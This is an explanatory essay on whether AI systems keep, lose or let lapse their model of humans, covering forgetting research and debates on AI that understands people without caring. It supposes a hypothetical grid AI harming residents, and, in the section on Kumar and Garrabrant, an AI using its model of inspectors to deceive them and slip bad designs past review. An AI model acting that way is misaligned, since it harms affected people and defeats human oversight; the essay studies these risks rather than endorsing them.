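A neural network doesn't forget things just because nobody asks about them. It stores what it has learned in its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and answering questions doesn't change them. Suppose robots replaced the grid AI's human crews and nobody ever trained the AI again. Thirty years later, it would answer a question about a tired lineworker just as it would have on the crews' last day. Most AI systems now work this way. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) describes today's models as largely static after deployment.

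The AI would lose its model of humans only if something changed its weights or replaced the network. An engineer who wants a smaller network might delete the parts that contribute least to its current work, such as a model of humans that the AI never uses. The company might also buy a new AI or train the old one further. Of these cases, researchers have studied further training the most.

Further training damages old knowledge mostly by overwriting it, but it can also cause something closer to fading. Many developers use *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step unless training on the data increases it again. An unused weight would shrink slowly: with the settings of one experiment in *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026), it would lose one part in five million at each step, or about 18 percent over a million steps.

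### How new training hides old knowledge

*Catastrophic forgetting* is a lasting loss of earlier abilities when a network learns something new. In *spurious forgetting*, the network stops giving the right answers but can recover them, because the knowledge is still in its weights. Someone who sees only the wrong answers can't tell which kind of forgetting has occurred.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, found both in a single training run. They invented people with hometowns, employers and other attributes, and trained a language model on two groups of them, A and B, until it could recall every fact. The groups' answers came from separate lists, so no one in group A shared a hometown with anyone in group B. The researchers then trained the model on new people whose answers all came from group B's lists, without showing it any of the old facts again.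 Its recall of group A went through three phases:

1. *Collapse.* Recall fell quickly, well before the model had learned the new facts.
2. *Recovery.* Recall partly returned as the model learned the new facts, although group A never reappeared.
3. *Erosion.* Recall then declined slowly and didn't come back.

To see why, imagine that the grid AI has learned thousands of facts about why human crews stopped work, and now has to learn why robots stop. The old answers are things like "exhausted" and "waiting for a permit", while the new ones are battery levels and fault codes. The questions have much the same form, so the network represents them in similar ways. In the simplified network that Palit and colleagues use to explain their results, the representation of question *i* is

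*kᵢ* = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · *eᵢ*

where μ is a part that all the questions share, *eᵢ* is a part specific to this question, and α is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much they share. Early in the new training, nearly every correction pushes the network toward robot answers. Because all the questions contain μ, each correction also moves the network's internal state for every old question. To a good approximation, the state *h* for an old question changes at the rate

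d*h*/d*t* = −α · δ

where δ is the average error signal from the new facts. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old question it is, so all the old states move together. The AI might now answer a question about a crew with a fault code, even though the information that distinguishes one crew from another has barely changed.

The recovery comes from *normalization*, a standard component that rescales each internal state to a fixed size. As the common shift grows, the part of the state specific to each question shrinks. At first this helps the AI learn about robots, because the specific parts favor wrong answers. Once the AI has learned that one robot has a flat battery and another has a jammed arm, the shift makes them harder to tell apart. Training then reverses the shift, for the old questions as well as the new ones. When Palit and colleagues removed normalization from their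 simplified network, the old facts never came back.

The common shift is therefore the reversible part of forgetting, while the lasting part consists of small changes, different for each fact, that build up as training goes on. When the researchers subtracted the common shift from the language model's outputs, the collapse disappeared and only the slow erosion remained.

Palit and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights that had already been trained on ordinary text. When the new facts linked invented people to random companies and cities, the model's recall of old facts collapsed and recovered as before. A larger set of invented people made the collapse deeper and longer. But when the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, recall of the old facts kept falling even after the model had learned all the new ones. Their explanation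 is that the kind of product is a clue to the kind of manufacturer, so the common shift stayed useful and training did not reverse it. Removing the single strongest direction of change from each block of weights brought back most of the old facts, which shows that they were still in the model.

Training a grid AI on robots would probably be more like the case with real products, since robots of the same type tend to fail in similar ways. Its knowledge of people could then stay hidden for as long as the training lasted, and someone would have to bring it back.

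### Finding out whether the knowledge is still there

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple test for hidden knowledge. The researchers trained a model on 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of the new training, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent. The researchers then took copies of the model from different points in training, briefly retrained each on half of the original questions, and tested it on the other half.

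The two halves had no questions in common, so the retraining couldn't have taught the model the answers on the test. A model that had lost those answers should have scored close to zero. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100 percent, and copies from the end of training scored 96 percent, though they got only about 20 percent right without the retraining. Most of the apparent forgetting was therefore a loss of access to facts the model still had, and only a few percentage points were a real loss of facts.

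Both studies are about isolated facts with one right answer, but understanding people is different. To predict that a crew will refuse overtime after the company has broken three promises, an AI has to combine what it knows about fatigue, resentment and trust. This might make the ability harder to destroy, because the knowledge behind it is spread widely, or easier to disrupt, because many parts have to work together.

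A closer comparison comes from *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (Chung, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which studied the loss of a skill in a model called Goedel-Prover-V2. Its developers had trained a general language model on 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics. The original model called outside tools, such as a weather service or a database, with 89.4 percent accuracy, but after the math training its accuracy fell below 5 percent. Chung and colleagues then trained it on 100 examples of searching a library of theorems, and its accuracy on the original tool-use test rose to 83.8 percent. Using 18,000 examples didn't raise it further, which suggests that the model was regaining an old skill rather than learning a new one.

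But the restored model was bad at recognizing when it didn't need a tool. The original model correctly avoided calling one in 80 percent of such cases. The restored model did so in 22 percent after training on 100 examples, and in 49 percent after training on 18,000. Chung and colleagues think this is because every training example involved calling a tool. Similarly, a grid AI that hurriedly relearned how to predict strikes from records of past strikes might predict one whenever a crew was late.

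Social understanding may have some protection against loss that tool use lacks. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) presents evidence that language models handle other people's mental states and the meaning of language in context in an integrated way. If so, any later training that required an AI to work out what people mean would also help maintain its theory of mind, whereas training on sensor readings and fault codes would not.

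### Have reasoning models lost some of their understanding of people?

Reasoning models learn to think at length before they answer, mostly by solving problems in math and code. If that training damaged a model of humans, they might do worse on tests of theory of mind than similar models that answer directly. The scores behind the mixed results of Gong and colleagues, in percent, are:

| Models (direct / reasoning) | Hi-ToM: beliefs about beliefs | ToMATO: mental states in conversations | ToMBench: emotions, desires, intentions and more |
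|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4 / 54.9 | 78.2 / 74.9 | 76.3 / 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off / on | 55.8 / 48.1 | 70.5 / 64.8 | 67.4 / 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off / on | 58.6 / 68.0 | 73.2 / 71.4 | 75.4 / 77.5 |
| GPT-4o / o3 | 60.7 / 74.7 | 82.2 / 81.7 | 79.7 / 81.8 |

Where the reasoning models did worse, the cause seems to be poor use of the knowledge they have. In the Qwen3 pairs, both scores come from the same weights, so turning thinking on can't have erased anything. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking after 1,500 tokens (words or pieces of words), its score on Hi-ToM rose from 48.1 to 70.6 percent, well above its score with thinking off. DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 54.9 to 69.1 percent when it had to answer without a list of options. In some cases, DeepSeek-R1 may also have run out of room before it reached an answer. The researchers limited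 most answers to 2,048 tokens, and its errors were concentrated among answers of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is roughly what that limit allows.

Newer models benefit much more from thinking. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another kind of shortcut in older tests. If Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watched someone move a cake, that single event settles where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks it is. Only 2.5 percent of the questions at Hi-ToM's highest level depend on a separate event for each layer of belief, whereas every main question in the paper's new test does. On the new test's four-layer questions, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 20.0 percent when they answered directly and 60.5 percent with thinking on, though the two averages may not cover exactly the same questions. Human participants, who couldn't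 reread the stories, averaged 6.7 percent, so a low score is compatible with a good everyday understanding of people.

To find out whether training damaged both modes of a network, researchers have to compare the network before and after training, not just compare the two modes. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) made this kind of before-and-after comparison in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They collected almost 26 million responses from 208,021 people in hundreds of psychology experiments and measured how well models predicted each response. Models that had only learned to predict text did better than versions with further training, by an average of 0.14 standard deviations over reasoning versions and 0.11 over versions trained to follow instructions. Both differences are small, but in one family of models, the gap for instruction-following versions grew from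 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations.

This agrees with the finding that training on human approval makes models worse at predicting how people bargain over many rounds. Binz and colleagues suggest that training on correct answers may have overwritten what a model had learned about human biases. But they didn't run a recovery test like Zheng and colleagues', so the knowledge could equally be hidden. They found that a model trained on some of the human data became 0.28 standard deviations better at predicting people in experiments it hadn't seen. It may have regained old knowledge or learned something new.

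So far, training on other subjects seems to have made models slightly worse at predicting people. It hasn't come close to destroying the ability, and some of the loss may be reversible.

### How an AI could keep its model of humans

How much a model forgets depends partly on how it learns. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to copy answers supplied by someone else, whereas in reinforcement learning it learns from its own attempts. Shenfeld and colleagues used both methods to teach a small language model math, science and tool use. When both versions did equally well on the new task, the one that copied answers had lost much more of its earlier ability than the one that learned from its own attempts, which had lost almost none. The tests of earlier ability included common sense, general knowledge and programming, but not theory of mind specifically.

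Their explanation is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model already had some chance of giving, so it tends to find a solution close to what the model did before. The more the model's behavior on the new task differed from its original behavior, the more it forgot. In the language models, this difference accounted for 71 percent of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the advantage mainly to learning from the model's own outputs, which it considers safer training data than internet text or other agents' experience. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined a model of the same size and found that reinforcement learning left more of its internal circuits intact but taught it the new task more slowly.

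Reinforcement learning doesn't prevent forgetting altogether. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) reports that models trained this way can lose abilities they had earlier in the same training run. Still, a grid AI that learned to manage robots by trial and error would probably keep more of its model of humans than one that learned by copying another system's decisions.

An AI could also practice its old knowledge while it learned something new. This method, called *replay*, adds a second term to what training tries to minimize:

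total loss = loss on the new task + λ · loss on old material

The second term penalizes the model for doing worse on old material or, in the version that works best, for changing its predictions there. The number λ sets the weight of this penalty. The old material may no longer be available, but Marek and colleagues found that a language model can write its own. In one experiment, they taught a tiny model addition, then how to reverse digits, then how to sort them, and finally a variant of addition. With ordinary training, the model forgot the earlier tasks each time it learned a new one. When a copy of the model generated examples of the earlier tasks before each new one, the model forgot none of them.

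They also taught a billion-weight version of Meta's Llama to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Ordinary training lowered the model's scores on science and general knowledge, but replaying text it had generated itself almost entirely prevented this. To produce that text, the researchers gave the model only the marker that begins a document and let it continue. The first three samples they show are the start of a report on a medical trial, a discussion of Cinderella and some Python code. An AI that had learned from human writing would therefore produce a lot of text about people without being asked. Replay could preserve its model of humans even if developers used replay only to prevent forgetting in general.

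An AI could therefore keep its model of humans without any new data from humans, if it had a reason to. This wouldn't take much effort, since Marek and colleagues by default used only a quarter as much replayed material as new material at each step. But replay can't add capacity to a network that is already full. A very small model that had trained on a huge amount of English and Spanish text could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. Most of the experiments by Marek and colleagues used models with at most 46 million weights and a single new task, so we don't know how well replay would work through decades of training on many tasks.

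### A preserved model goes out of date

Replay can also leave an AI with an outdated understanding of living people, because a penalty on changing its predictions about old material preserves the false ones along with the true ones. If crews in 2030 would do almost anything to avoid night shifts but crews in 2050 prefer them, an AI that replayed its old knowledge perfectly would still offer a bonus for working nights.

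The strike example gives an idea of how much an outdated model could hurt the AI's performance. When the grid AI had no robots, perfect knowledge of whether the crew would strike was worth 20 points, and a prediction that was right 60 percent of the time was worth nothing. Suppose that the AI's predictions start out 95 percent accurate, which makes them worth 17.5 points, and that their advantage over a coin toss shrinks by an invented rate of a tenth each year as people change. After five years, they would be 77 percent accurate and worth about 8 points. After ten years, they would be 66 percent accurate and worth about 3, and after 15 years they would be worth nothing. If the AI still trusted them after 20 years, it would do worse than if it had no model and always chose the plan that didn't involve the crew.

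The experiments on forgetting can't detect this problem, because a model passes if it still gives the old answer. A grid AI could get a perfect score on Zheng and colleagues' test and still be wrong about everyone now alive.

Some knowledge about people stays accurate much longer than the rest. In 2050, people will presumably still get tired after 16 hours awake and resent a broken promise, but what they consider a fair wage, whom they trust and what they mean by a particular phrase could all be different. The AI itself would cause some of these changes, since people who grew up with a power grid no human had ever repaired would have expectations about it that nobody in the AI's training data had.

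Knowledge of particular people may go out of date fastest, and an AI probably couldn't keep it current just by updating their personnel files. Binz and colleagues found that giving language models details such as a participant's age, nationality and education hardly improved their predictions of that person's responses. To predict a particular crew chief, the AI would probably have to watch how that person behaves, which stops being worthwhile once the crew no longer affects the AI's choices.

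The risk that the model becomes outdated is therefore a stronger objection than forgetting to the claim that an AI would keep its model of humans. An AI can recover hidden knowledge from its weights, but they contain nothing about changes after it stopped learning about people. It needs new observations to learn about those changes, and it could go for years without noticing this, because no human crews would be there to prove it wrong.

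### Successors that never learned about people

The grid company will eventually replace its AI, and the new one will have only what it learns in its own training. One way to train a successor is *distillation*, in which a new model learns to reproduce the outputs of an old one. A company that wanted a small model to manage robots might distill only the old AI's decisions about robots. The old AI's model of humans would then have no effect on the training data, so the successor wouldn't learn it from that data.

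Existing distilled models show how much of the ability to model humans can be kept through distillation. A version of Qwen with 32 billion weights that learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers scored 57 percent on Hi-ToM and 71 percent on ToMATO in Gong and colleagues' tests, compared with 55 and 75 percent for DeepSeek-R1. A version with 7 billion weights scored only 35 and 49 percent, but its lower scores could be due to its small size rather than to distillation. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* also reports, without a satisfactory explanation, that distilled models did much worse than other reasoning models on FANToM, a test of who knows what in a conversation that some people have missed part of. All these models had learned from human text before distillation, so a successor that started without that training could lose far more.

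The same is true of most training from experience today. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) explains that developers start with a model that has learned from text, rather than making it discover good behavior from scratch, and keep it close to that starting point so that its language doesn't drift. A model that then spends months solving problems by trial and error adds experience to what it learned from human writing. Reinforcement learning looks so safe in the studies of forgetting partly because the model of humans was there at the start and the training didn't move far from it.

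A successor could instead learn from experience alone. DeepMind's MuZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. A future AI might learn to run a power grid in a simulator with robots, storms and broken lines but no people. Like the agents in the cooking game, it would start with no knowledge of anyone, and it would also have no partners to learn about. If it ever needed a model of humans, Zheng and colleagues' method wouldn't help, because there would be no hidden knowledge to recover.

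Developers still have good reasons to use human text. It contains most of what anyone has written down about electricity, metal and weather, and a successor that learned from it would also learn about people. Removing the information about people would be difficult, since even a repair manual is written for a reader who might misunderstand it. But developers might have less reason to use human text once AI systems had written better manuals for each other. They may also run out of new human-written data. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* cites an estimate that this may happen between 2026 and 2032. They could still reuse old text, but a successor that learned about people only from that text would start with an outdated model of them.

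This could happen without anyone deciding to get rid of the model of humans. The company might choose the successor because it repairs lines faster and uses less electricity, and test it only on repairs. The successor could then be deciding when to switch the power back on without ever having learned what a lineworker is, even if the old AI's weights, including everything it knew about lineworkers, were still stored on a disk.

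## Does an accurate model of humans restrain an AI that does not care about them?

Step 6 of the argument, in which restraint ends when the modeling does, holds only if the modeling was restraining the AI in the first place. An AI that never learned what a lineworker is might electrocute one by mistake, but an AI that understands lineworkers perfectly and does not care about them might do it knowingly, because waiting for them to climb down would delay the repair.

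Whether it was depends on how the AI chooses. Suppose it scores each option like this:

score = expected progress toward its goal − *w* · expected suffering

Suppose an AI that runs a power grid gives suffering a weight of *w*. Cutting off a district's power on a January night would let a factory finish an order, which is worth 10 points to the AI. If the AI predicts that the cut would cause 40 units of suffering, it leaves the power on only if *w* is above 0.25. If a less accurate model leads it to predict only 5 units, *w* must be above 2. If *w* is zero, the AI cuts the power whatever it predicts.

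Suffering can also affect the first term. If freezing residents would sue the company or sabotage its lines, hurting them slows the AI down, so it has a reason not to hurt them even with a *w* of zero. It loses that reason once it no longer depends on them. So a prediction of suffering changes a choice only if the agent counts the suffering against an option, either because it cares about the suffering itself or because of what the suffering leads to.

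Programmers can directly make an AI give weight to others' welfare. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) designed Empathic DQN, a reinforcement learning agent that combines the value it expects for itself with an estimate of the value for other agents nearby. They wanted to reduce the harm that an agent does to others when it pursues only its own goal. The approach assumes that some things, such as physical injury, are bad for every agent in roughly the same way. This is reasonable for two robots in a corridor, but an AI that runs a power grid has never been cold, so it can't judge from its own experience how bad cold is for people.

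### "The genie knows, but doesn't care"

An AI could know exactly what its programmers meant and have no reason to do it. The best-known statement of this point is Rob Bensinger's 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care", which responds to the hopeful argument that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would be clever enough to know what people meant when they told it to be friendly. Bensinger argues that programmers have to choose an AI's goals before they fully understand human values, and that the AI keeps pursuing those goals after it has become smart enough to see what the programmers got wrong.

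The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit where Bensinger, Yudkowsky and Soares have worked on AI risk, uses people as an example of how a mind can understand a goal without adopting it. Natural selection made sex pleasurable because sex leads to children, but learning this does not turn people against contraception.

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, objects to using Bensinger's essay to show that MIRI always believed AI would easily understand human values and that the hard part was making it care. In Barnett's reading, the essay's genie cares a great deal about the goal its programmers gave it and pursues that goal exactly, but doesn't care what they intended. Barnett argues that MIRI therefore expected two separate difficulties: writing down a goal that captures what people value, and getting an AI to pursue it.

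Barnett thinks language models have made the first difficulty look smaller. GPT-4, OpenAI's main model in 2023, could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, and it did so in answers that anyone could check. An AI that merely understood human values might lie about them or stay silent. Barnett also points out that GPT-4 generally did what its users meant. In a 2017 talk, Soares had called the enchanted broom in *Fantasia* a fairly realistic picture of AI. Mickey Mouse tells the broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. Barnett doesn't expect language models to fail that way.

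Barnett quotes Soares as recalling that people always expected an AI to be able to learn about human values by reading Wikipedia and watching some humans, and that the hard part was making it care. Barnett may well be right about what MIRI used to say, but this matters little for whether a model of humans restrains an AI. Barnett says explicitly that GPT-4's ability to recognize good outcomes doesn't show that it cares about bringing them about.

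The behavior of language models is more relevant. A model asked to cut a hospital's heating bill usually won't suggest turning off the heat in January. This is evidence that developers can connect a model's knowledge of people to its behavior, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is enough by itself. Pretraining teaches a model to predict both a nurse's next message and a con artist's, and the same knowledge of people helps with both. Developers then train the model to give answers that people approve of, which rewards it for acting on what people mean.

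Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), attributes more of language models' decent behavior to pretraining. Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, argues that an AI can do difficult things in two ways. It can imitate people who do them and pick up their ordinary decency as well. Or it can search for whatever actions bring about a result, in which case it will lie or do harm whenever that works, unless its programmers find a way to prevent it. Byrnes thinks language models work mainly by imitation and superintelligence will have to work mainly by search.

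A commenter replied that developers already train language models with more and more reinforcement learning, and that a model that starts from imitation might keep humanlike goals as it gets better at search. This would fit the finding that reinforcement learning tends to leave a model close to its earlier behavior, although nobody has tested that over anything like decades of training. In both accounts, the model's decency comes from how it learned to behave, so a superintelligence that learned about people through search would know as much about them without acquiring that decency.

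### Offenders who could empathize when told to

Psychopathy is the nearest human case of understanding people without caring about them. About 1 percent of people and 10 percent of male prisoners have it, according to the University of Groningen's *People with psychopathy can empathize with others* (2013). The article describes an experiment in which Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of offenders with psychopathy and a comparison group while they watched films of two people's hands touching in a loving, dismissive, painful or neutral way. The researchers then showed the films again and asked participants to "feel with the receiving or the approaching hand," as quoted in Live Science's *Coldhearted Psychopaths Feel Empathy Too*. Finally, a researcher touched the participants' own hands in similar ways to find the brain regions that respond to such touch firsthand.

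During the first viewing, the offenders had less activity than the comparison group in regions that process movement, touch and emotion. When they tried to empathize, the difference almost disappeared. Valeria Gazzola, who helped supervise the work, told Mental Health Today that psychopathy may be more "a reduced propensity to empathise" than an inability to do so (*Psychopathic criminals can switch empathy off and on, research suggests*).

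*Rational, emotional, or both?* reviews earlier work showing that people with strong psychopathic traits do about as well as others on tasks where they are told to take someone's perspective, but considerably worse on tasks where doing so is up to them. It also describes evidence that they may recognize that something is wrong and do it anyway.

But *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls this interpretation of Meffert's results somewhat speculative, because brain activity is indirect evidence of what someone feels or understands. Another scanner study, *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking* (2013), found a difference that instructions did not remove. When participants imagined another person in pain, those with higher scores for the interpersonal and emotional traits of psychopathy responded less in the amygdala and insula, two regions involved in emotion.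 So some of these offenders may lack part of the ability as well as the inclination.

If Meffert and colleagues are right, their offenders resemble an AI that has kept its model of humans without using it. Asking them is enough to start the modeling, but it may not be enough to protect anyone, because the researchers measured brain activity during a film, not how participants then treated another person. The University of Groningen account suggests that having an intact capacity but a weak reflex could help psychopathic people be ruthless when they hurt someone and sly when they seduce someone. They could use their understanding of others when it was useful, without it getting in the way at other times.

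### Does imagining someone's feelings create concern?

For most people, unlike psychopaths, imagining how someone feels seems to go together with caring about it. In many psychology experiments, participants learn about a person in trouble, such as an accident victim, and then report how sympathetic, tender or compassionate they feel. Beforehand, the researchers tell some participants to imagine the person's feelings ("imagine-other"), some to imagine being in the same situation ("imagine-self"), and some to stay objective and detached. Others get no such instructions. McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane (2020) combined 177 comparisons from 85 papers in *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?*

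| Comparison | Experiments | Difference in concern, in standard deviations (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Imagine-other vs. stay objective | 107 | 0.68 (0.61 to 0.76) |
| Imagine-self vs. stay objective | 17 | 0.56 (0.37 to 0.75) |
| No instructions vs. stay objective | 13 | 0.45 (0.35 to 0.55) |
| Imagine-other vs. no instructions | 18 | 0.08 (−0.02 to 0.17) |

The last two rows suggest that most of the difference in the first row comes from people trying to stay detached, and that the first row alone overstates how much taking another person's perspective increases concern. People who got no instructions felt nearly as much concern as those who deliberately imagined the victim's feelings. McAuliffe and colleagues conclude that people who notice someone in distress usually feel concern without being told to, and that making an extra effort to imagine that person's feelings adds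 little or nothing.

The first row is also the least trustworthy. It contains more statistically significant results than experiments of that size should produce, which suggests that some nonsignificant results went unpublished. The estimate ranged from 0.05 to 0.68, depending on how McAuliffe and colleagues corrected for this. The estimate comparing no instructions with staying objective varied less, from 0.36 to 0.53. None of the 18 experiments in the last row was large enough to reliably detect a difference as small as 0.08, so imagining might add a little.

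This suggests that more modeling doesn't create concern, at least in people who already have an ordinary amount of it, though less modeling may reduce it. In the scoring formula, the volunteers have a *w* above zero, and trying not to think about the victim lowers the suffering they take into account. Alternatively, an instruction to be detached may lower *w* directly, or people told to be objective may be embarrassed to report feeling tender.

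It is unclear how far this extends beyond the laboratory. The participants were mostly Western students, and the victim was usually one person who seemed to deserve help. A few experiments suggest that instructions to imagine someone's feelings increase concern in people who normally have little of it, but none tested a clinical group, so we don't know whether this holds for psychopathic offenders. Other research that McAuliffe and colleagues cite finds that people are more likely to enjoy the misfortune of a member of a rival group than to feel concern about it, and that they enjoy it because they understand that the rival is suffering.

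We can't infer from any of this what would happen in an agent whose *w* was zero from the start, because the volunteers all already had whatever makes people care. To find out whether an AI would have it too, we need some idea of where it comes from.

### Can concern come free with a model?

Beren Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, argues that any agent with a learned *reward model*, a common design, would tend to develop some concern for others. A reward model predicts how rewarding a situation will be from the way the agent represents it internally. An animal's brain needs one because it receives simple rewards, such as pain or the taste of food, but has to evaluate a huge number of situations, most of them new. Being hurt and watching someone else get hurt have a lot in common, so the brain represents them in similar ways. The reward model may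 then treat the other's pain as bad too, even though it learned only from the animal's own pain.

A toy example makes the mechanism clearer. Suppose an agent predicts its reward from two features, each of which is 1 if true and 0 if false:

predicted reward = *a* · (someone is in pain) + *b* · (I am in pain)

Its own pain gives it a reward of −10. If it has experienced only its own pain, the two features have always occurred together, so any *a* and *b* that add up to −10 fit its experience. If it starts both at zero and adjusts them equally, each ends up at −5. The first time it sees another agent in pain, it predicts a reward of −5 for itself.

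Keeping "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" entirely separate would prevent this, but Millidge estimates that an agent would need at least twice as much storage and data, because it would have to learn every concept twice. The theory predicts that animals feel more empathy for those similar to them, which they generally do. It also predicts that empathy is widespread among mammals, and Millidge cites studies in which rats would not pull a lever for food if doing so shocked another rat.

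Millidge does not think that understanding people is enough by itself to produce empathy. AIXI, a theoretical agent that calculates the best possible action for an exactly specified goal, would predict people very well but feel nothing for them, because it has no need for a learned reward model. Millidge also argues that psychopaths differ from other people in more than their lack of empathy, because they often have poor emotional control and take extreme risks. In this account, their lack of empathy is one result of reward models that work badly in general.

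Byrnes (2024), in *Against empathy-by-default*, replies that learning would soon remove any such concern. The agent in the toy example predicts −5 when it sees someone else in pain, but the reward it gets is 0. It corrects its prediction each time, until *a* is 0 and *b* is −10, the only values that fit both kinds of experience. Byrnes compares this to tofu and feta. A child who loves tofu might be pleased to see feta for the first time because they look alike, but would stop being pleased after tasting it. Adults can easily like one and dislike the other, and telling their own meals from other people's is even easier.

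Someone commenting on that essay suggested that the correction might never completely remove the concern in a very social species, because another animal's well-being often predicts one's own. In the toy example, if other agents' pain led on average to a loss of 3 for this one, *a* would settle at −3. Byrnes replied that children have selfish reasons to want their parents healthy and happy, but those reasons end when the children can support themselves. People drop plenty of other childhood habits once their situation changes, and he sees no reason why this one should last. By the same reasoning, a powerful AI's concern for humans would lapse if it came only from depending on them and that dependence ended. If the grid AI had learned to dislike its crews' suffering only because suffering crews did worse repairs, *a* would begin to move back toward zero when the robots arrived.

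When another commenter under the original post predicted that strong optimization would remove the effect, Millidge agreed that it probably would, but said the spillover might still give developers something to build on if they trained an AI to extend it. That seems about right, though optimization can remove the spillover only if the AI keeps learning. If developers froze its reward model early, some spillover could survive while the model stayed frozen. It would also be a strange kind of concern, strongest for whatever most resembled the AI, and a person suffering from cold has little in common with an AI running in a data center.

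Adults do still wince when they see someone kicked, so something must be protecting human concern from correction. Byrnes thinks it is a set of social drives that evolved for the purpose. Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, proposes two main ones:

- *Sympathy Reward* makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering.
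- *Approval Reward* makes it pleasant to think that people one likes or admires think well of one. Byrnes believes that it grows into pride in being honest or helpful, even when nobody is watching.

Both drives also have a reversed form that people feel toward enemies. The same accurate picture of someone's misery can therefore hurt or please, depending on which drive it sets off. Byrnes uses "empathetic simulation" for imagining another person's state of mind. People can do this with any motive or none, so a torturer may be very good at it.

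Byrnes's account of these drives is a sketch, and it concerns a hypothetical AI that learns the way a brain does. But if it is even roughly right, such an AI would have no concern for people unless its programmers wrote something similar into its rewards. Including only Sympathy Reward could be dangerous, because the AI might strap everyone to tables and keep them on heroin to make them feel good. It would have a high *w* and an excellent model of human pleasure, but no regard for what people wanted. Byrnes is also unsure whether Approval Reward would survive a great imbalance of power. An AI that wanted admiration might find it easier to alter people's brains than to earn it. One reason the drive might survive is that some people try to live up to the standards of figures whose opinions they cannot alter, such as Jesus or a cartoon character.

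An agent that cares about people can still avoid the effects of that concern by not thinking about the people it hurts. A commenter under Millidge's post likes hamburgers and doesn't think about how the meat is produced because they expect to be disgusted. Another commenter, replying to Byrnes, adds that not thinking about someone has almost no downside when that person has no power, because failing to predict them has no consequences. This is one way power could reduce concern without changing *w*.

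### What an accurate model can do without concern

An AI that does not care about people can still use its model of them in harmful ways, such as working out which lie an engineer will believe or which official will take a bribe. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant therefore call for more work on AI that models humans less.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that an AI's model of humans makes human inspection of its work less reliable. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and people check the design before anyone builds it. If the AI knows a lot about transit and nothing about people, a design that looks good to the inspectors probably is good, because the AI had no way to aim for their approval. If it also has a model of the inspectors, it may have found a bad design that they will like. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student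 who studies old exams instead of the subject, which raises the student's score but makes it a poor measure of what the student knows.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of the AI's designs are good and inspectors approve 90 percent of the good ones. If they also approve 20 percent of the bad ones, an approved design has an 82 percent chance of being good. If the AI has learned what inspectors overlook and gets 80 percent of the bad designs past them, that chance falls to 53 percent, barely better than the 50 percent chance for a design that was never inspected.

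Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about mistakes in building the AI. If a programmer accidentally reverses a plus or minus sign, an AI that solves puzzles will fail at them, while an AI that represents human preferences in detail might pursue the opposite of what people want. They expect the very worst outcomes to require information about people. If an AI correctly valued what humans value, its enemies could also threaten those things. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

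By this standard, the successor trained to run the grid in a simulator with no people in it has an advantage. Kumar and Garrabrant mention that an AI trained in a computer-generated world is much less likely to develop a model of humans than one trained on human text and video. The successor could still switch on a power line while someone was holding it, but it would be bad at persuading the company's engineers that nobody had been hurt.

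Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that avoiding human models is difficult. Most of what people want from AI is hard to specify without referring to people, and even a transit system has to suit its passengers. Puzzles also contain clues about whoever wrote them. An AI that could only prove theorems or manufacture things with atomic precision would model people very little, but it isn't obvious how its owners would use those abilities to bring about a good future. The two researchers conclude that developers should decide early whether to use human models, and then either use them very well or avoid them entirely. Developers of language models have in effect already decided to use them, since they train their systems on human writing from the start.

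The case for keeping an AI ignorant of humans is strongest when the AI does one technical job under supervision. It is weaker when the AI already controls people's heating, because it can then hurt them without manipulating anyone.

### What people would lose

Suppose the grid AI gives people's suffering no weight, no longer depends on them and follows no rules about them. It would cut off the district in January whether its model of the residents was perfect, outdated or missing. If the model then lapsed, the residents would lose no protection, because that ended when the AI stopped needing them. Step 6 gets the cause wrong in this case. The restraint and the modeling both depended on the AI needing the residents, so they would end at around the same time, and one could easily be mistaken for the cause of the other.

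People might even benefit slightly if an AI stopped modeling them, since the AI would be easier to surprise and worse at deceiving them. But an AI has reason to keep modeling its opponents until they can't threaten it, and by then people would have few ways left to use the advantage.

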